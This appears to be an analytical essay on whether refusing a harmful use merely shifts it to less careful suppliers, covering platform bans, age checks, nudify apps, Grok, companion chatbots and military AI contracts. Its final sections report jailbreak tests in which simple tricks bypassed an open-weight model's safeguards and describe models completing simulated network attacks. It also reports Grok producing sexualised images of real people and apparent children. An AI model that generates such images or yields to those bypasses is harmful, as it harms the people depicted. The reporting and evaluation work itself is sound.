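Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two later communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. In November 2017, it had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness. Comparing the 120 days before and after, the researchers estimated that the move cut daily posts by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, which implies an r of about 0.45 and 0.27 respectively. The number of newcomers also fell, by about 78 and 215 people a day.

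The researchers matched accounts by username and found that people who moved to the new sites typically posted less than they had on Reddit. Among the 8,651 matched members of r/The_Donald, the typical fall was about 43%. The average member posted more on the new sites than on Reddit, apparently because the people who moved had already been unusually active, rather than because the bans had provoked them to post more.

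On r/The_Donald's new site, the share of toxic posts among those that mentioned favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, jumped by 42% and then slowly declined. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity for r/Incels. If we treat the 42% as a rough measure of relative harm, k is 1.42 for r/The_Donald and rk is about 0.64, so the move reduced total harm by about a third. However, a toxicity score measures how rude a post is, so it could miss an increase in the planning of harassment or violence, which might be easier on a site that the community runs itself.

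These values of r are probably too low, because the researchers followed each community to only one website. Members who went to Telegram or Gab instead would count as having stopped. The Parler study covered ten alternatives and included people who read without posting, so part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from how they measured replacement.

The rest may come from differences between the users. On Reddit, people could come across r/The_Donald while looking for something else, and such casual readers are unlikely to follow a forum to a separate website. Parler's users had already left mainstream platforms for a fringe one. Preparation may matter too. The moderators of r/The_Donald created their backup site in 2019, advertised it at the top of the forum and let people reserve their Reddit usernames there. Reddit banned r/Incels only about two weeks after first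 restricting it, and that community kept less of its activity. A long public warning gives people time to prepare a substitute, though two cases can't establish that this explains the difference.

Some evidence suggests that fringe platforms can be less harmful to outsiders than mainstream ones. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) studied far-right users who had accounts on both Twitter and Gettr, a fringe alternative. They were more toxic on Twitter, where they could abuse political opponents, so for this kind of abuse k was below 1. But the paper also found that people whom Twitter had banned were more active on Gettr, and stayed there longer, than similar users who could still use both, so a ban can also give a fringe platform more committed users.

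Banning a person may be more effective than banning a platform, because followers don't always move to another platform with a banned celebrity. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that total online attention to influencers fell after platforms banned them. Their followers may have switched to similar influencers, which a measure of attention to the banned person would not show.

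### Age checks on pornography sites

American age-check laws for pornography sites are a direct test of whether customers leave a careful supplier for a careless one. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to check visitors' ages, and more than 20 other states have followed. Some large sites complied and others ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in these states with searches in a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend. They published their analysis plan in advance and tried many reasonable variations of it. They found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51% and searches for the largest non-complying site had risen by 48.1%.

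The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that nearly everybody switched. The increase replaced about 94% of the lost searches if both sites began with the same number, but only about 47% if the non-complying site began with half as many. People could also have gone to smaller sites, which would raise r. Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, because regular visitors can type in a site's address without using Google.

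Other people kept using the same sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person appear to be somewhere else, such as a state without an age check. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that searches for VPNs jumped by 47% in the week the checks took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. The check has failed to stop these people, but they haven't moved to a less careful supplier.

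The laws are meant to protect children, but Google doesn't report searchers' ages. If most of those who switched were adults who didn't want to show identification, the laws may still have kept many children away. Ford suspects the reverse, since survey evidence suggests that minors use VPNs more than adults do. If so, the laws would mostly deter adults. Tracking the same teenagers' visits before and after a law took effect would provide better evidence.

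The legislators had tried to keep users from moving to other sites by applying one rule to all of them. In practice, the rule restrained only the companies that chose to obey it, which gave the others an advantage. An AI company that checks its users' ages would face the same disadvantage if regulators let its rivals ignore the requirement.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers most of the obvious substitutes for any one platform, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube, Facebook and X. Companies that systematically fail to comply face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double.

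The first official results show a modest effect. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The second survey covered 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

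Account ownership fell by 10.3 points and use by 4.4. Many platforms let people watch videos without logging in, so some children who lost their accounts probably kept watching. Watching without an account may still be an improvement if messages from strangers and personalised feeds cause most of the harm, but these figures don't measure either. The figure for use also records only whether a child used a platform, so it could miss a large fall in time spent there.

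Most children who had accounts before the ban still had one in March, either the old account or a new one. The University of Newcastle in Australia found a similar pattern in a study that followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used somebody else's. Only about two-thirds had encountered an age check, and many of those checks just asked them to state their age.

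So far, the Australian ban is better evidence of weak enforcement than of displacement. If most children can stay on TikTok, few need to look for a more dangerous alternative. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they might not hold under stricter enforcement. The regulator is investigating five of the largest platforms, and courts were due to hear legal challenges to the ban in November 2026.

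### Nudify apps in the app stores

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Apple and Google ban them from their app stores. In January 2026, during an outcry over the use of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress people in photos, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project checked whether the two companies enforced their bans. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or barely dressed. People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, though some presumably wanted them for other kinds of pictures.

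Apple removed 28 of the nudify apps and later restored two, according to a CNBC report relayed by Techyes, while Google suspended several. Campaign for Accountability investigated again in April, and its *TTP Report* (2026) says that both companies were still approving such apps and that their search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led people to them. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven, and that 31 of the apps in the April investigation were rated suitable for minors.

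A company that advertises an app it has banned can't blame the continued supply on less careful rivals. Much of what remained available after January was in the same two stores. Each company could therefore take the first step towards reducing r on its own, by removing similar apps together and rejecting new ones.

Nudify services also run on websites and through bots in messaging apps such as Telegram, but the watchdog's counts cover only the app stores. The download totals can't show whether users moved either, because they are cumulative and the January and April investigations covered different sets of apps. To find out where people went, researchers would need weekly visit counts for the main websites and bots before and after each round of removals. They would also need to separate new users from people who had lost an app, since a rise in visits after January, for example, could reflect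 publicity about Grok.

### One gatekeeper or several

Apple has reason to remove an app even if Google keeps it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that 38 of the apps in the January investigation were in both stores. But an iPhone owner can't install an app from Google's store, and few people will buy a second phone to get one. The realistic substitutes for an iPhone owner are a website or a similar app that Apple has missed, and Apple can remove the similar app whatever Google does. When both stores act, they protect more people, but neither makes the other's removals much more effective.

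App stores can't remove websites, but websites need companies to host them and, if they charge, to process payments. Action by those companies could lower r further, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that of every 100 people who lose a nudify app, 50 would install another from the same store, 20 would use a website and 30 would give up. If the store removes only that app, r is 0.7. If it removes all such apps, and half of the 50 turn to websites while the rest give up, r falls to 0.45. If hosts and payment firms then cut off half of the website users, who also give up, r falls to about 0.23.

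The websites that survive might be worse, because they would be the ones most willing to ignore the law. They would have to be more than four times as harmful as the original app to cancel the benefit. They could be that harmful to some victims if they also made sexual images of children or published users' pictures.

Parler's removal shows that action by several gatekeepers isn't enough if it targets only one supplier. Apple, Google and Amazon all dropped Parler, and its users went to Gab, Rumble and other sites that were still running. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once, but their study didn't test this. The Australian ban covers many suppliers, but in its first months the platforms let most children stay. None of these cases combined broad coverage with strict enforcement, so they can't show how low r would go if a government or a group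 of companies managed both.

Even that combination would miss people who run an open-weight image model on their own computers, since they don't need an app store, a web host or a payment firm.

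## AI companies that refused a use: sexual content, companions, surveillance and weapons

Until 2025, many people who ran image models at home got them from Civitai, a website for sharing open-weight image models and small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular subject. Thousands of these files reproduced the faces of real people, mostly women, and some users made pornography with them. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. Payment companies had been pressing it to restrict its content, and a new American law, the Take It Down Act, had made it a crime to publish fake intimate images of someone without their consent.

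Within two months, users had copied many of the files to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, often under names that hid whom they depicted. Journalists at 404 Media counted more than 5,000 there in July. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had earlier found about 35,000 such files on public sites, most of them on Civitai, so perhaps one in seven had reappeared. The share of use that continued could be higher, because users probably copied the popular files first and anyone who had already downloaded a file still had it. But Civitai had let newcomers search by name and browse sample images, and the disguised copies were harder to find, so the ban probably deterred new users more than it stopped existing ones.

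MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for fake celebrity pornography, closed the same month. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had cut it off permanently and that it had lost data. Viewers could immediately find similar videos elsewhere. But the site had also been a forum where people commissioned videos and taught one another how to make them, and a successor would need much longer to rebuild that.

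### Grok and the pictures of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what happens when a large company supplies something that most of its rivals refuse. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI's owner Elon Musk also controls, began replying to women's photos with requests that Grok undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Even after a safety patch, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent, according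 to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

Nudify apps had offered much the same service for years, but Grok probably added to the total number of users instead of only taking them from existing suppliers. It was built into a social network and needed only a one-line reply, so it reached people who would never have looked for a nudify app.

A version with safeguards makes little sense for these images, because the person who needs protection is the one pictured, and a safeguard that protected her would amount to refusing to make the image.

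### Companion chatbots

Replika is an app that gives each user a chatbot companion. Its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. Many users thought of their chatbot as a partner, and some were so upset that moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide helplines.

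Other apps already allowed erotic chat, but a new chatbot is a poor replacement for a particular companion, and many users wanted theirs back. In late March, after about seven weeks, Luka restored erotic chat in Replika for people who had joined before February, so Replika itself filled the gap for those users.

The break-even condition leaves out this kind of distress. If withdrawing a product does a one-time harm W to people attached to it, total harm changes by

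hQ(rk − 1) + W,

so a restriction can do more harm than good even when rk is below 1. A company can make W smaller by giving notice, or by closing the feature only to newcomers, as Luka ended up doing.

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, gave notice that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It limited their daily use until then and offered them interactive stories as a replacement. Several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of talking to one of its chatbots.

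Teenagers could move to a general-purpose chatbot the same day. Nine months later, OpenAI launched a more guarded substitute, a teen version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on explicit content, self-harm and eating disorders, and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. This last rule removes much of what makes a chatbot a companion, so the teenagers most attached to Character.AI had the least reason to choose it. The safeguards may also be weaker than they look. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

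### OpenAI's plans for adult content

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. This defence appeals to adults' freedom and does not depend on whether a rival would supply the same thing.

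OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it was concentrating on other products, TechSpot reports. It also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Axios gives two more reasons: investors were alarmed that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Any minors it mistook for adults could have reached the erotica.

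In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Grok, with its "Spicy" mode, and many companion apps were available throughout. Axios describes demand for erotic AI content as booming but difficult to track, so nobody can say how much of the use OpenAI refused moved to Grok and the companion apps.

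The careless rival's behaviour helped to keep OpenAI out of the market, because it showed investors what could go wrong. The displacement argument implies the opposite, that a careless rival pushes a more careful company to enter.

### Whether a guarded version protects people or makes the use normal

The case for launching anyway is that adults who want erotic chat can already get it. A large company can check ages, refuse to depict children or real people, and notice when a user is in distress, while a small companion app may do none of this. Adults who switched from such an app might be safer, as smokers are when they switch to e-cigarettes.

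The opposing argument is that offering a version with safeguards makes the use seem normal. Relatively few people look for an erotic chatbot, but a setting in an everyday app would reach people who had never considered one. A leading company's approval also affects what others will tolerate. Investors and payment firms are wary of sexual AI partly because well-known companies avoid it, and their wariness makes it harder for careless suppliers to grow. OpenAI's retreat is some evidence that this pressure still works.

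The people who switched to a guarded version would probably be adults who chat with invented characters, and their use may do little harm anyway. Launching might prevent little harm while exposing any minors the age check missed. That gave OpenAI a good reason to wait for a better age check, whatever Grok was doing. The case for launching would be stronger if unguarded apps were harming many adults and people used those apps much less wherever a guarded one was available.

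### Face search and police facial recognition

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built technology to identify people from photos of their faces and had decided not to release it. Clearview AI, founded in 2017, eventually supplied such a tool. It copied billions of photos from social media and other websites without asking permission, and let police search them by face. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had used it by January 2020, when the New York Times brought it to wide attention. Privacy regulators in several countries later ordered the company to delete data or fined it.

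The displacement argument was right that a less careful supplier would come, but Clearview didn't start until about six years later, and it sold mainly to the police. A smaller website, PimEyes, lets the public search by face, but its reach is far smaller than Google's. If Google had added face search to its search engine in 2011, anyone with a phone could have identified strangers in the street for the rest of the decade. Measured by the number of people able to search, r was probably far below 1, even if each Clearview search was more dangerous than a Google search would have been. The delay also gave the US Congress time to regulate face search, but it didn't do so.

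Collections of cases like these tend to make r look higher than it is, because a refusal is more likely to be reported when a rival steps in than when nobody else builds the product.

Over four days in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies pulled back from police facial recognition. IBM left the general facial recognition business. Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition system for a year, and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Police departments kept buying from specialists such as Clearview, NEC and Idemia.

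The specialists already supplied much of the market, so they replaced the three companies immediately. But the three companies had not withdrawn much. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police departments anyway. When the amount of use withdrawn, Q, is close to zero, a refusal can't prevent much harm or move much of it elsewhere, so any good it does has to come from its influence on opinion and law. Later that year, Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned their police from using facial recognition, though local campaigners had been pushing for bans well before the companies acted.

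### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after about 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to NeuronFeed, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other contractors carried on, and the data-analysis company Palantir soon took a leading role. Air Force Times (2026) describes Palantir's Maven Smart Systems as a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and says its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. Google's departure didn't stop Maven, but this doesn't show how fast the project would have grown with Google's help.

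Google dropped its promise in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI development. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. It still refuses some military projects. Tom's Hardware reports that, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

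By early 2026 Maven relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

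Amodei told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which is similar to George the chemist's reason for refusing the weapons job.

The government's objection was partly practical. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that both categories had large grey areas and that the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military would have to call them in real time for an exception.

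On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Companies usually make the displacement argument to justify their own choices, but here a customer used it to press a supplier to give in.

Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Nine weeks later, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on those networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

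Replacing Claude took much longer than signing the contracts. A contractor told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the switch in the hope of a settlement. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, more than a month late, according to a Korean report citing the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models in the meantime at nominal cost.

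Other parts of the government still wanted some access to Anthropic's models. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the company's new Mythos model in April, after the ban.

The record shows that substitutes existed and roughly how long they took to arrive. Because the work is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the military now watches more Americans, or gives AI more control over weapons, than it would have if Anthropic had agreed. Anthropic's contracts had also always forbidden the two uses it refused, so there is no earlier level of use to compare with. Most of the work the Pentagon moved to substitutes was work Anthropic was happy to do.

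### What the contracts allow

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says its deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI has published some of the deal's wording. Google's terms are known from press reports, including eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
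|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses within a special usage policy | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Department policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
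| Technical safeguards | Anthropic cannot see or block use | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them on request |

OpenAI's surveillance clause at first banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. *All Lawful Use*, written by anonymous guest authors for Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that this law lets agencies buy data about Americans from private companies and, with a few exceptions, analyse it as they like. In the past, nobody had the staff to read it all, but an AI could search every message and give each citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

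On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. It also said the Department had agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. These terms address the guest authors' main example on paper, but the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and the law lets agencies keep data on Americans that they collect incidentally while watching foreigners. Anthropic's ban, as the court describes it, did not depend on intent.

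The difference is larger for weapons. OpenAI's restriction applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and the Department can rewrite it. OpenAI replies that its contract cites the January 2023 version. It also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and that its own models run only in the cloud. The guest authors respond that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone just as a remote human pilot can.

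OpenAI may still be better placed to enforce its terms. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it off. OpenAI says it runs its own filters, has staff with security clearances involved, and could end the contract if the government broke it. If its filters can block a lawful use that crosses its red lines, the weaker wording matters less. But the guest authors could find no published clause that gives OpenAI this power, and Hegseth had insisted that no vendor should have a veto. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems.

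It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was the less careful supplier that the displacement argument requires. It accepted looser rules but may be better able to enforce them. The full contract and a record of the requests its filters blocked would each settle part of the question.

Google's terms look weaker on both counts. The company has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help change its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

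### How one refusal affects the next

Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's contract. Scientific American reports that OpenAI added the surveillance terms after a backlash from the public and its own staff. That backlash would have been far smaller if Anthropic had quietly agreed. The Decoder reports that users pushed Claude past ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This partly supports the claim that a company can influence its rivals by refusing a use, even when it loses the customer.

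The influence did not extend to Google, which less than two months later accepted looser terms than OpenAI's. Companies had also seen how a refusal could hurt a company. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but noted that the Department was free to choose its own vendors. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

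OpenAI, one of the most likely substitutes for Anthropic, also held back from classified contracts before February 2026. It says its safeguards weren't ready, and Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it was happy to leave the burden to Anthropic. OpenAI took on the work once the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, partly, it says, to calm relations between the government and the AI companies.

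The dispute also led the Pentagon to avoid depending on one supplier. Michael told CNBC, in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, that relying on a single partner was "irresponsible", and that the Department had signed up a range of providers, including open-source ones. When Claude was the only model on classified networks, replacing it took more than seven months. Once several models are certified, the next company to refuse can expect the military to replace it much faster.

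## AI models that were withheld or released in stages

The Pentagon had to replace a model it already relied on. When a company withholds a model that nobody relies on yet, the effect depends first on how soon someone else offers an equivalent with fewer safeguards. A gap of a few months can still prevent a lot of harm if people use the time to prepare.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt, but withheld the full version. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) says the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and disinformation. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) says OpenAI also withheld the code and the training data. OpenAI released the model in stages, with 124 million parameters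 in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, released a full-size model before OpenAI did. They and their colleagues published it on 22 August in *OpenGPT-2*, having trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate. By then OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated it, according to VentureBeat. A full-size model was therefore unavailable to the public for about six months, and OpenAI withheld its own version for nearly nine.

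OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, and withholding the model was the only protection. The copy therefore had no fewer safeguards than the original, and the relative harm, k, was about 1.

Before releasing the full model, OpenAI and its partners studied the risk. On release, OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell University survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version published in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Since the August version was almost as convincing, this lack of evidence suggests that releasing the full model earlier would have done little harm.

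Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the exercise was a useful experiment in deciding when to publish risky research. But Vanya Cohen, one of the two graduates, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. Cohen's point is strongest for the last few months. In August, OpenAI said evidence of malicious use could still change its plans. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

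### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It gave access to a small group of users and put everyone else on a waiting list. The company had removed many violent and sexual images from the training data, and it blocked prompts for such pictures and for lifelike images of real people.

On 22 August, four and a half months later, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model of broadly similar ability. It had no block on real people's faces, and anyone running the model could switch off its filter for sexual images with a small change to the code. Stanford researchers later found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset that supplied its training images. Many of the add-on files that Civitai hosted, including those depicting real women, were made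 for Stable Diffusion and its successors.

A less careful supplier did fill the gap, and k was well above 1 for fake sexual images. But OpenAI's caution probably did not cause this. The academics behind Stable Diffusion had described their method in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 was public. Even if DALL-E 2 had been open to everyone from the start, its filters would have sent people who wanted images that OpenAI forbade to Stable Diffusion. The waiting list mainly delayed ordinary users.

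While DALL-E 2 had a waiting list, OpenAI watched how early users behaved and improved its filters. It dropped the list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests competitive pressure, though OpenAI credited better safety systems and had already begun inviting a million people in July. The improved filters applied only to DALL-E 2, so they didn't protect people from misuse of other image generators.

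### Claude in 2022

Anthropic could have released the first Claude in the summer of 2022. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said the company held back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Claude reached the public in March 2023 (*What is Anthropic’s Claude and what is it capable of?*).

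On the favourable reading, Anthropic's restraint delayed a race by several months. Google was also keeping a capable chatbot, LaMDA, largely to itself. Amodei says that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, so a release by any of them might have prompted the others to follow. ChatGPT's release did prompt others, and both Google and Microsoft announced chatbots within ten weeks.

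On an unfavourable reading, Anthropic only changed who began the race. It joined about three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, with fewer users and less money than it might have had. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic spread inside OpenAI before OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out. If those rumours influenced the decision, Anthropic hastened the race by building Claude, even though it kept Claude private.

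Under each of these readings, the race started later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude that summer. The readings differ on how useful the delay was. Anthropic used part of it for safety research that it published, including a December 2022 method for training a model to follow written principles. But it gave up its chance to lead the consumer market, and according to Amodei, a leading company has more influence on its rivals. It also isn't clear that OpenAI was less careful, since it had trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. The harm Anthropic feared came from the race itself, so it mattered little which company's chatbot was safer. OpenAI's internal messages from the autumn of 2022 would show whether it would have launched ChatGPT at about the same time without the rumours.

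### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations that secure important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic limited access because of the model's skill at hacking.

To break into software, a hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't allowed. The research group Epoch AI treats these skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was about three months ahead.

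Harder tests showed that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI explains that several of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. On other tests, both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference.

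How quickly rivals caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. One test from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). Only weeks later, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By late June, a version made for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the network attack. The simulation has no defenders and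 no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing it is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-protected company.

Those rivals had safeguards, so they weren't the careless suppliers that the displacement argument is about. The closest to one was the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model's weights were public by mid-September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

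Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was highly capable of building complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but open-weight models have also done badly in outside tests. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

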